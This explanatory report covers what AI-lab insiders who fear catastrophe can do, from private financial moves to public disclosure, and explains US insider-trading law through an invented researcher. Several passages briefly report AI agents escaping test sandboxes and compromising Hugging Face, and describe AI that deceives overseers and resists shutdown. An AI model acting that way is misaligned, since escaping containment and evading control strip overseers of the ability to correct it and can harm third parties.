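# When insiders at AI companies believe the risk is high: acting privately, speaking internally or going public

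## What can an alarmed insider do?

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence believe that it could cause a catastrophe within years. They work at labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Insiders are current or former employees, contractors or directors who know things about a lab that the public does not. An insider who fears such a catastrophe can make changes in her own life, argue her case at work, leave, or tell someone outside. Securities law, employment contracts, whistleblower statutes and ordinary morality all bear on the choice, and they sometimes conflict.

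The choice drew wide public attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many senior people in the industry "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he had heard the same people express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

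The complaint's first claim, that insiders are afraid, has decent support. Axios' reporters had been talking with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them increasingly spooked. The second claim, that executives tone this fear down, is harder to judge. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a public warning of his own only days before Coxon resigned. Neither statement was reassuring, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the private assessments are worse, or by how much.

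### What insiders fear, and how many researchers share the fear

"Catastrophic risk from AI" is a loose term. Axios describes several routes to disaster under that heading: people could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, an autonomous system could deceive its overseers and resist shutdown, or AI could start improving AI faster than anyone can follow. Researchers also disagree about how bad an outcome has to be to count as catastrophic, which matters a lot when someone quotes a percentage.

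The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts. The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean about 800 million deaths. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe under two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates rise to 5% and 10%.

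MIT researchers set a much lower threshold for catastrophe and got much more alarming numbers. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 272 experts they surveyed gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years on current trajectories. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026), so a very expensive cyberattack would qualify. The experts thought pragmatic countermeasures would reduce the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to 5.

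Hubinger's figure is high compared with these panels' estimates. He put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at more than 10%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 5% to a far smaller disaster by 2050, even in the fast scenario. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts extinction at 10% or more, a level of risk he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

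Most AI researchers do not work at the leading labs, and extinction is not what most of them worry about first. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. This is weaker evidence of calm than it looks, because the question did not ask for probabilities, and a researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about a harm she considers certain. The answers also date from the summer of 2024. Even then, four in ten respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead (Tech Brew, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems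 and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys' questions differ too much to prove a trend, but the results are consistent with one.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The research may persuade people who read it, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read it. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right, and the same uncertainty applies to Marks's remark about senior staff.

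Older survey results still circulate in this debate. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The median was again 5% in the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in one of these surveys, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

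An insider who puts the risk at 10% or 15% is probably above the median of her profession, but not eccentric. Experts are too divided for her to claim that they agree with her, or for her employer to plausibly claim that they all think she is wrong.

### The choices, from least to most open

| Choice | What the insider does | Who learns of her concern | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private action | Sells shares, moves house or stores supplies, and gives no reason | Nobody, or her family | Mostly, at a cost |
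| Internal voice | Tells a manager, a company hotline or the board | A few people inside the company | She can drop the matter, but they will remember it |
| Quiet exit | Resigns over the concern and does not state the reason publicly | Perhaps some close colleagues | She may not get the job back, but she can still speak later |
| Confidential report | Tells a regulator or another authority, and asks it to protect her name | A few officials | She can stop helping; the officials keep what they have |
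| Anonymous contact with the press | Gives a journalist information and asks for anonymity | The journalist, then readers, who do not know who she is | Not after publication |
| Public statement | Posts, testifies or signs a letter under her own name | Everyone, including her employer and the next one | No; she can only correct it |

The last three are all disclosure, which means telling someone outside the company. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger in one's own organisation to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company. A complaint to the board can therefore be whistleblowing, while an interview about the general future of AI may not be.

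An insider who acts privately, for example by selling her shares or house, protects herself and perhaps her family but warns nobody. A colleague who notices the sale has to guess the motive, which could as easily be a divorce or a change of school. Securities law also regulates private action more closely than the other options, because the US disclose-or-abstain rule requires an insider with important unpublished facts about a company to make them public or not trade its shares.

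A worried employee who quits quietly tells the public nothing and can no longer see what is happening inside the company. Many departures fall somewhere between silence and a warning. One Anthropic employee left with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises"; Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* remarked on how vague it was. Readers of such a letter learn that its writer is frightened, but not whether he saw something alarming at the company or what it was.

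Anonymity has a similar drawback. Readers who do not know the source cannot check her job, record or grudges, and have to rely on the journalist's judgement. Knowing her name helps them judge her much more than it helps them judge her claim. Axios told its audience that the insiders' warnings, including the signed ones, were "impossible to validate or appraise".

Insiders can go public without resigning or acting alone. Hubinger and Marks both kept their jobs when they posted, and Marks made clear that he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing it. A company would find it hard to single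 out one signatory among a thousand, particularly when its chief scientist has also signed, as OpenAI's did. However, a thousand people can agree only on fairly general wording.

The last column of the table gives an insider some reason to begin near the top, since someone who has kept quiet can still speak later but cannot take it back afterward. But if the danger is real, a delayed warning may come too late to be of use, and an insider who has left the company in the meantime no longer knows what is going on inside it.

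### Opinion, argument and confidential fact

Whichever choice the insider makes, much depends on what she passes on. It may be an opinion, an argument that anyone could make from public facts, or a fact that the company keeps confidential.

An insider who says "I put extinction above 10%" is giving an opinion, which she can usually share legally. The main exception is a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, which can forbid even statements based on public facts. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to such figures because no data support them and the percentage sign makes the speaker sound as though he knows something the rest of us do not. The first objection seems right, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. Axios makes the related point that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty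 about a new technology, while outside it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster. An insider who gives a number should therefore explain what it is based on.

Readers can judge an argument from public facts without trusting the insider who makes it. *Pacing the Frontier* makes mostly this kind of argument. It says that labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any one of them from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. The signatories' jobs mainly help the argument get attention. Arguing this way raises few confidentiality concerns, and the moral questions are the ones any public speaker faces, such as whether the argument is sound and whether the alarm will do more good than harm.

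A confidential fact, such as an unpublished test result or an unreported incident, may be the one thing outsiders could not have learned elsewhere. That would make it both the most useful thing an insider could tell them and the most dangerous for her to disclose. She has probably promised in writing to keep it secret, and securities law applies if investors would care about it. Publication might also give a rival a trade secret or an attacker a method. The interests of the people at risk weigh in favor of disclosure, and those people made no promise to the company.

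The boundaries between the three are not always clear. Confidential facts can become public. When OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the incident was confidential to the staff who first found out. By September anyone could use it in an argument, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that it had led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development. Opinions can also reveal confidential facts. Axios argues that insiders deserve a hearing because they see models that the public has not seen. If so, their opinions are valuable partly because they draw on secret information. A researcher who announces that her estimate of the risk has tripled since last month has disclosed no test result, but attentive listeners will conclude that there was one.

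### An invented case

Suppose a researcher named Ruth works at an AI lab and puts the risk of a catastrophe from AI at 15%. Last week she watched an unreleased model escape the closed environment where her team was testing it, and the lab hasn't told anyone outside the company. She owns shares in the company. She and her husband have begun to talk about moving the family somewhere remote.

Ruth is invented, but her situation is not far-fetched. Marks wrote in September 2026 that models from more than one developer had recently "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments", as Nolan reports. Her 15% is an opinion, the escape is a confidential fact, and the shares and the move are matters for private action. She faces at least these questions:

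- May she sell her shares now? Does it matter whether the 15% or the escape is what moves her to sell?
- If she moves her family and tells no one why, does she wrong the neighbours and colleagues who would have wanted to know?
- Whom inside the company should she tell about the escape, and how long should she give them to act?
- If the company already warns investors in general terms that its models might behave dangerously, has it said enough for her?
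- May she state her 15% in public while she still works there, and can she do so honestly without mentioning the escape?
- Which outsiders could she lawfully tell about the escape itself, and what would protect her afterwards?
- Several colleagues saw what she saw and have said nothing. Is she overrating it, or is each of them waiting for someone else?
- If she resigns, should she say why?
- How sure does she need to be before she does something that she cannot undo?

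## What do insiders do in private, and what does it show?

Few lab employees have said publicly that they changed their own lives because of what they expect from AI, as Ruth would be doing if she moved her family somewhere remote. Most of the familiar examples are researchers outside the labs, and several of the stories are known only second-hand.

### Retirement savings

The clearest case from inside a lab is Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who told a podcast that he had stopped saving for retirement. According to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, which summarises a Business Insider article, he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental tasks, is close. He finds it hard to imagine keeping money in an account until he is 60 because he expects everything to look different by then. That reason is consistent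 with expecting that people won't need savings, as well as with expecting that nobody will be alive to spend them.

Bricken may not be the only one. TBPN Digest's *Is the American dream obsolete?* (2026) says people at Anthropic "reportedly" skip payments into their 401(k), the standard US workplace retirement account, because they think AI will make such savings irrelevant. The digest names no source, so this is closer to rumour than evidence. It adds that the choice is easier at a company whose valuation had jumped from under $10 billion to $500 billion in a few years. An employee with millions of dollars in shares gives up little by skipping a 401(k) contribution.

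The better-known examples work at nonprofits. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Wong for The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) that he puts nothing into his 401(k) because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Wong much the same, but he expected full automation by the time he could draw the money, if people were still here at all. He had given another reason in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), where he said he wanted his money to be "more liquid" in case of an AI-enabled war or some other disaster, which assumes that he would survive and could still use the money.

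Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, recommends the same behavior, but because he is optimistic. In January 2026 he told people not to worry about saving for retirement because AI and robots will create such abundance that "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). An empty retirement account alone therefore doesn't show whether a researcher agrees with Soares or with Musk.

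Worry about AI can also make people save more. Holistic News reports that Haroon Choudery, a former Facebook analyst, thinks he has only a few years left to build wealth for his children before AI makes work like his irrelevant. It also reports that the philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of the more dramatic predictions, has raised his savings slightly. By contrast, the economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon told Marketplace in 2023 that they weren't saving for their children's college and were taking a very expensive holiday instead.

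Private conversations are more informative than pension accounts because an interviewer can ask for reasons. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers at the leading labs off the record, for about an hour each, and asked how optimistic or pessimistic they were. She described the results to Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them had no idea, and many thought there would be few jobs left. Sun found a "quiet consensus" that mass job losses will come within a few years.

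She interviewed a mix of friends, acquaintances and strangers, so we can't infer from "almost everyone" what percentage of lab staff hold this view. The consensus was also about jobs, not extinction. Even so, her interviews are the best evidence so far that researchers are gloomier in private than the public might assume, at least about jobs.

Sun also noticed that fear draws people to the labs. She told 80,000 Hours that the AI community promotes the belief that anyone without "literal equity in frontier AI" will have no economic leverage later. A researcher who believes this will take a job at a lab and keep her shares, so a frightened insider may buy shares rather than sell them.

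### Shelters and supplies

"Henry", an AI researcher whom Business Insider interviewed under a pseudonym, wants to build a shelter with high-grade air filters and a three-year supply of food. Holistic News reports that he sees about a 50% chance that AI will begin to threaten humanity within the next few years, and that he fears germs designed by AI or with its help. Holistic News doesn't name his employer, so he may not be a lab insider.

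Henry's plan reveals more than an empty retirement account would. Air filters and stored food make sense against a pandemic that some people survive, and they would be useless against an AI able to hunt down every human being. But a shelter need not imply a 50% estimate. The startup Fønix advertises one for $39,000, which a well-paid researcher could decide to spend on a much smaller risk. (Its founder warns of AI-enabled biological disasters too, and of course he has shelters to sell.)

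In 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told his team that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". Fortune (2025) took the remark from an excerpt of the book *Empire of AI*. His stated reason was that governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists would need protection, though people often repeat the remark as proof that he feared his own creation. He also said that going into the bunker would be optional. Talking about a future bunker is weaker evidence than building one, and he left OpenAI some months later.

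The story about Sam Altman has even less detail. In *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*, Landymore mentions in half a sentence that Altman has admitted to preparing for a doomsday in which an AI system releases a deadly virus. Landymore doesn't say what the preparations are or when Altman made them.

More modest precautions are almost no evidence of how high a person thinks the risk is. The forum post *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* offers a short checklist for "severe but survivable disruptions to daily life", though its author considers most doomsday prepping irrational. Stored water and tinned food cost little and would also help after an earthquake, so someone who thinks an AI disaster is very unlikely could sensibly keep both.

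### The founders' share sales

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026. The only existing shareholders who sold shares in the offering were seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei. Each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which cites the final prospectus. Ben Mann, whom the company still calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven, as Dina reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026).

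The figures don't support the suspicion that people who know how dangerous the technology is were cashing out. Amodei sold about 1.4% of his shares, and each founder kept around 237 million, worth more than $19 billion at the offering price. The 3,378,378 shares that each founder sold come to almost exactly $250 million at $74, the middle of the price range that Anthropic first announced. The seven apparently chose the same round sum of cash, which looks more like joint financial planning than seven private estimates of the risk.

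Founders could make the same sale for ordinary reasons. Almost all of a founder's wealth may be in one company, and financial advisers would usually suggest moving some of it elsewhere, whatever the company makes. Founders may also need cash to pay tax bills. Anthropic's co-founders may also sell shares to fund donations, since they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). This last explanation is slightly weaker because US donors can often give shares directly and avoid tax on the gain.

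Selling shares for dollars also offers little protection against extinction, which would make both worthless. Selling makes more sense for someone who fears trouble specific to the company, such as an accident followed by lawsuits, or a rival with a better model. Amodei had already said publicly that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly, so the sale could hardly reveal a secret fear.

The small size of the sale doesn't prove that the founders are calm, either. A large sale by founders at a listing might frighten investors and lower the value of the shares they kept, and the terms of the offering bar them from selling a further 29% of their shares until about 180 days after the debut. One Anthropic director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the offering price, for about $5 million. If the founders' sale suggests fear, then by the same logic Liddell's purchase suggests confidence,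 but both inferences are weak. Whether an insider's sale is lawful is a separate question, which depends on what unpublished facts she knows.

### Why not bet on doom?

Sceptics often argue that people who predict an AI catastrophe don't really believe in it. If they did, the sceptics say, they would bet on a market crash or at least stop paying into a pension, and most do neither.

The obvious way to bet on an AI disaster is to sell AI companies' shares short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. She makes money only if the price falls while she, her broker and the stock exchange all still exist, so she collects nothing if AI kills everyone. If AI causes a lesser collapse, she may be paid in a currency that buys little. AI shares might also double several times before the disaster, which could bankrupt her years before the fall in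 price she correctly predicted.

One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity, $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity was still here in 2030. If *p* is the chance of extinction by then, Yudkowsky's expected repayment is $200 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the $100 he received only if *p* is above 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects to repay $180, and should turn the bet down unless she badly needs the money now. She could therefore refuse the bet and still believe in a risk that most people would find terrifying.

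People who stop saving for retirement make a similar bet with themselves, since they enjoy the money now and regret it later if the world survives. Suppose Ruth sees a 15% chance that AI will kill her before she retires, and expects life to go on much as it does today otherwise. Her fear reduces the expected value of a dollar in her pension to about 85 cents. That is a reason to save slightly less, but nowhere near a reason to stop. People already have roughly that chance of dying from ordinary causes before they reach 65, and most of them save anyway.

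A commenter on the forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* argues that saving still makes practical sense, because people will want money in old age if the world carries on roughly as it is, and US retirement accounts tie it up less than people suppose. So a researcher can be very worried about AI risk and still pay into her pension every month. Someone who stops altogether probably has another reason, such as a much higher estimate of the risk, a belief that money will stop mattering, or so much company stock that the pension makes little difference.

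### From conduct to belief, and from belief to truth

To see how much an outsider could learn from an insider's decision to stop saving for retirement, suppose that a lab has 1,000 employees and that 20% of them are alarmed about catastrophe. Suppose also that 30% of the alarmed staff stop saving, and that 10% of the others stop for unrelated reasons. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

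| | Stop saving | Keep saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not alarmed | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

If Ruth's neighbour hears that she has stopped saving, he should raise his estimate of the chance that she is alarmed from 20% to about 43% (60 out of 140), which still makes it more likely that she isn't. If he hears instead that she is still saving, his estimate should fall only to about 16% (140 out of 860). The sceptics' argument relies on this small drop, so it is very weak.

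The result depends heavily on how many calm people behave the same way. If 20% of calm people stop saving, perhaps because they share Musk's optimism or have grown rich on shares, the estimate drops from 43% to 27%. Share sales at a listing are even weaker evidence, because nearly everyone who can sell has a good reason to. If 90% of alarmed founders and 80% of calm ones would sell a little, a sale raises the estimate from 20% to only 22%.

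An act is stronger evidence that an insider believes the risk is high when few unworried people would do it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested (become his to keep), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had also said publicly what he believed, so the lost equity mainly makes it harder to doubt that he meant it.

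So far all of this concerns what a person believes, but an outsider can learn less from it about whether she is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lab's new model is seriously dangerous, and that each employee has a 65% chance of being alarmed if it is and a 15% chance if it is not. On average, 20% of staff would again be alarmed. These numbers probably overstate how well employees can judge the danger.

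If Ruth honestly told her neighbour that she was alarmed, he should raise his estimate that the model is dangerous from 10% to 32.5%. (Out of 1,000 such cases, she would be alarmed in 65 of the 100 dangerous ones and 135 of the 900 safe ones, so 65 of the 200 cases in which she was alarmed would be dangerous.) If he learned only that she had stopped saving, he should raise it to only about 16%, because people have many other reasons for not saving.

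If ten employees had each judged the model from separate evidence and all stopped saving, the neighbour's estimate that it is dangerous would rise to about 97%. But Ruth's team all watched the same model escape from the same test. If they react as one, so that either all ten are alarmed or none is, ten empty retirement accounts would make the neighbour practically certain that the team was alarmed. His estimate that the model is dangerous still could not rise above 32.5%, the figure he would reach from Ruth's word alone, because the other nine would have added no new evidence about the model.

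Real colleagues fall somewhere between these extremes. They share test results, eat together and listen to the same podcasts, and some will copy a friend's pension decision without much thought. Thorstad told Business Insider that many people in Silicon Valley live and work with like-minded people, and that they find it hard to get out of an extreme view of AI once they are deep in it. His remark is a good reason to count a group of friends at one lab as closer to one witness than to ten, though it doesn't show that the extreme view is wrong.

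Selective reporting makes this problem worse, because a researcher who has stopped saving is more newsworthy than one who still pays in 6% a month. Unless readers know how many insiders a journalist asked, they can't estimate how unusual the frightened ones are.

### What outsiders lose, and what an insider may keep to herself

When private preparations stay hidden, the public loses some weak evidence about what insiders believe and even weaker evidence about the danger. It loses more by not hearing their reasons. Ruth's neighbour would learn more from one frank conversation with her than from her bank statements, and more again if she could tell him about the escape. But Sun points out that most people don't know anyone who works at an AI lab, so the hints that insiders drop at dinner reach a small and fairly privileged circle.

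The public knows little about employees' share sales either. Anthropic's eight officers and directors must report their trades, but its other employees need not. According to Novaknown, the terms of the offering let employees, consultants and some other insiders sell a combined total of up to 315 million shares from the first trade, and outsiders have no way to see who did. Even with a list of sellers, outsiders could not easily tell who sold out of fear and who sold for other reasons, such as buying a first house.

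Aggregate figures would be more useful than information about named individuals. A lab could publish the share of its staff who pay into the retirement plan, alongside the share at a software company with similar pay and stock wealth. An anonymous survey asking staff for their risk estimates and reasons would be better still. It would show how many people are worried and about what, without anyone having to disclose their personal finances.

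An ordinary employee has a strong claim to privacy about those accounts. Ruth shares her savings and address with her husband and children, who never joined an AI company. A family that has moved out of fear also has good reason not to say where it went, since, as Qureshi notes, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. It is harder to say whether Ruth can morally justify protecting her own family while warning nobody else, but a duty to warn would not require her to publish her pension statements.

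The claim to privacy weakens as a person gains power over what the public hears. The law already takes some financial privacy away from directors and senior officers. If a lab built a bunker for its staff, investors and regulators could reasonably ask what it was for, because it would be a company matter rather than a household one. The claim is weakest for an executive who tells the public that her company's models are safe while she stocks a shelter because of them. She can keep the shelter's location private, but she should correct her public statements.

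## When does securities law forbid acting quietly on inside knowledge?

Ruth can stop paying into her pension for any reason. Selling shares in her lab is different, because the person who buys them doesn't know about the escape. US law protects that buyer mainly through Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote in 1942. The rule bans fraud and deceit in the purchase or sale of any security, so it covers shares in a private company as well as those on an exchange. Its text does not mention insider trading, so the SEC and the courts worked out case by case how it applies to insider trading.

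### Disclose or abstain

The disclose-or-abstain rule dates from a 1961 SEC decision, which Manabat quotes in *Artificial Insider*. A director of the aircraft-engine maker Curtiss-Wright had told a partner at the brokerage Cady, Roberts & Co. that the board was cutting the dividend, and the partner sold shares before the news was out. The SEC held that insiders must tell the people they trade with any material facts they know through their position. Where disclosure would be "improper or unrealistic", the SEC added, "the alternative is to forgo the transaction".

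The second option matters more for Ruth. She would comply fully if she kept her shares and never told anyone about the escape. The Supreme Court stated the general point in Basic v. Levinson (1988): "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." An insider who knows of a serious danger therefore has no duty under this rule to tell the public about it, however many lives are at stake. (Her employer has disclosure duties of its own towards investors.)

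She has also promised to keep the lab's secrets, so she can't easily make a sale lawful by posting the test results online first. Under the "disclose or abstain" rule, most employees therefore have to abstain from trading.

### Texas Gulf Sulphur

Seven years later the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, adopted the SEC's rule in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968). Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, had spent years looking for minerals in eastern Canada, and in November 1963 it drilled a first hole near Timmins, Ontario. Its chief geologist estimated by eye that almost 600 feet of the core held 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc, and a chemical test later gave similar figures. Five experts at the trial, all on the company's side, had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole.

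The company wanted to buy the surrounding land before anyone else learned of the ore. Its president ordered the exploration team to tell nobody, not even other officers and directors, and the team hid the hole and drilled a worthless core elsewhere. The court accepted that the company had a legitimate reason for secrecy. But over the next four and a half months, the people who knew about the hole, and others they had allegedly tipped off, increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235 and from no calls to 12,300. A call is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it is worth little unless the share price rises.

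By April 1964 newspapers were reporting rumours of a big discovery. The company put out a press release calling the rumours unreliable and the drilling inconclusive, and four days later it announced at least 25 million tons of ore. Its shares had closed at about $17 on the day drilling began. They closed at about $36 on the day of the announcement and sold for about $58 a month later.

The trial judge had cleared almost everyone who bought before 9 April, reasoning that the early results were too remote to matter to the market. The appeals court disagreed, saying that the importance of a fact about an uncertain event depends on "the indicated probability that the event will occur and the anticipated magnitude", considered against the whole of the company's business. In November a mine was only a possibility, but the possible mine was so large that a reasonable investor would have wanted to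 know about it.

The judges also looked at the insiders' own trades. Four of the insiders had spent more than $100,000 on shares and calls, and some of the buyers had never bought a call before. The court wrote that the timing "virtually compels the inference" that the drilling results had influenced them. Although the company's experts testified that one core doesn't prove a mine, the court called the insiders' trading "the only truly objective evidence" that the discovery was material.

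This inference is much stronger than any an outsider could draw from an empty pension account, because the purchases followed a specific event and were out of character. Suppose Ruth and four teammates all sell shares in the week after the escape, having sold none in the previous year. Their lawyers would struggle to argue that the escape was a routine test result. This reasoning is slightly unfair to an insider who panics over something trivial, since it treats her panic as evidence against her. Still, the Supreme Court agreed in Basic that insiders' trading can indicate that a fact is material.

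People who knew only part of the secret were liable too. Huntington, a company lawyer, had no detailed knowledge of the drilling, but he had helped with the land purchases and then bought a call option for the first time in his life. The court inferred that he understood enough. By the same logic, an engineer at Ruth's lab who never saw the escape but helped shut the model down that night might hold inside information. A director named Coates phoned his broker minutes after the company had finished reading its announcement to reporters. This was still too early, because the news had not yet reached ordinary investors.

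### Facts, forecasts and the "total mix"

Under the same ruling, an insider must share basic facts before she trades, but not her "educated guesses or predictions", because outsiders with the same facts can make their own. Ruth's 15% is a prediction of this kind, so she need not share it, provided that it rests on arguments anyone could read. She would have to disclose the escape before trading, because it is a basic fact.

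Without that line, the probability-and-magnitude test would lead to the strange result that nobody who believed there was a 15% chance of catastrophe could ever sell a share, because few things would be more material to an investor.

In Basic v. Levinson, the company Basic had publicly and falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold after the denials sued. The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. For uncertain events such as a merger, the Court adopted the Second Circuit's test, which balances the event's probability and magnitude.

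In Ruth's case, suppose that news of the escape would create a 20% chance of a long delay to the model, and that a delay would cut the share price by 30%. The expected fall is 0.20 × 30% = 6%, which most investors would want to know about. For a small fault with a 1% chance of causing a 5% fall, the expected fall is 0.05%, which they would probably ignore. These figures are invented, and courts weigh probability and size by judgement, with no fixed threshold.

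Ruth's lawyer could argue that investors might treat another escape as old news, because Samuel Marks had already mentioned such escapes in public. The company's size matters too, since an escape that would seriously affect a business devoted entirely to AI might be a minor matter at Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising. But the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause some of its development work, which shows that an escape can have commercial consequences. A court could rule for or against Ruth, and the ruling would probably depend on the details of the escape.

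### Who owes the duty?

Texas Gulf Sulphur applied the rule to "anyone in possession of material inside information". The SEC Historical Society describes this as the pre-eminent insider-trading rule of the following decade. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in Chiarella v. United States (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that produced takeover documents. He figured out the target companies' names, which the documents concealed, bought their shares and made about $30,000. The Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who had sold him the shares, since he was not their agent and they had placed no trust in him.

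Having a secret is therefore not enough. A stranger on a train who overhears Ruth's manager discussing the escape can generally trade on what he hears. Ruth can't, because employees who learn secrets through their work owe a duty to the company's shareholders, and courts extend the same duty to lawyers, consultants and others who work for the company temporarily. (EU and British law is stricter here and can catch the stranger as well.)

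In United States v. O'Hagan (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a second basis for liability, the misappropriation theory. Under this theory, a person commits fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a takeover. He did no work on the deal and owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but he deceived his firm and its client by secretly buying the target's shares and options, and he made over $4.3 million.

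Because the deception lies in the secrecy, the Court accepted that someone who tells the source of the information that he is going to trade doesn't commit this particular fraud, though he may break other duties. Ruth can't use that exception to sell her own lab's shares, because she also owes a duty to the lab's shareholders, and telling her manager about the sale wouldn't inform them.

### Dirks and the fraud at Equity Funding

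In Dirks v. SEC (1983), the Supreme Court considered a case in which an insider wanted to expose a danger and the people he told made money from the information.

Ronald Secrist was a former officer of Equity Funding, a company that sold life insurance and mutual funds. In March 1973 he told Raymond Dirks, a New York analyst who specialised in insurance shares, that fraud had vastly inflated the company's assets. Equity Funding had invented tens of thousands of insurance policies. Secrist said regulators had failed to act when employees made similar allegations, and he urged Dirks to verify the fraud and make it public.

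Dirks went to Los Angeles, where senior managers denied the allegations but some employees backed Secrist's account. He urged The Wall Street Journal's local bureau chief to write about it, who declined because he feared a libel suit and found such a huge fraud hard to believe. Neither Dirks nor his firm owned any Equity Funding shares. But he discussed the allegations openly with clients and other investors, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding holdings.

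Over about two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in the shares. California's insurance regulators seized the company's records and found evidence of the fraud only after that. The SEC then filed its complaint against the company, and the Journal ran the story on its front page on 2 April.

The SEC also brought a case against Dirks for passing inside information to people who traded on it. It only censured him, because he had helped expose the fraud. The Supreme Court overturned the censure, six to three. It held that a person who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by giving the tip, and that the insider breaches it only if he personally benefits. Benefits include money, a reputation that will lead to later earnings, and making a gift of information to a friend or relative who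 trades. Secrist wanted to expose a fraud and gained nothing, so neither he nor Dirks had broken the rule.

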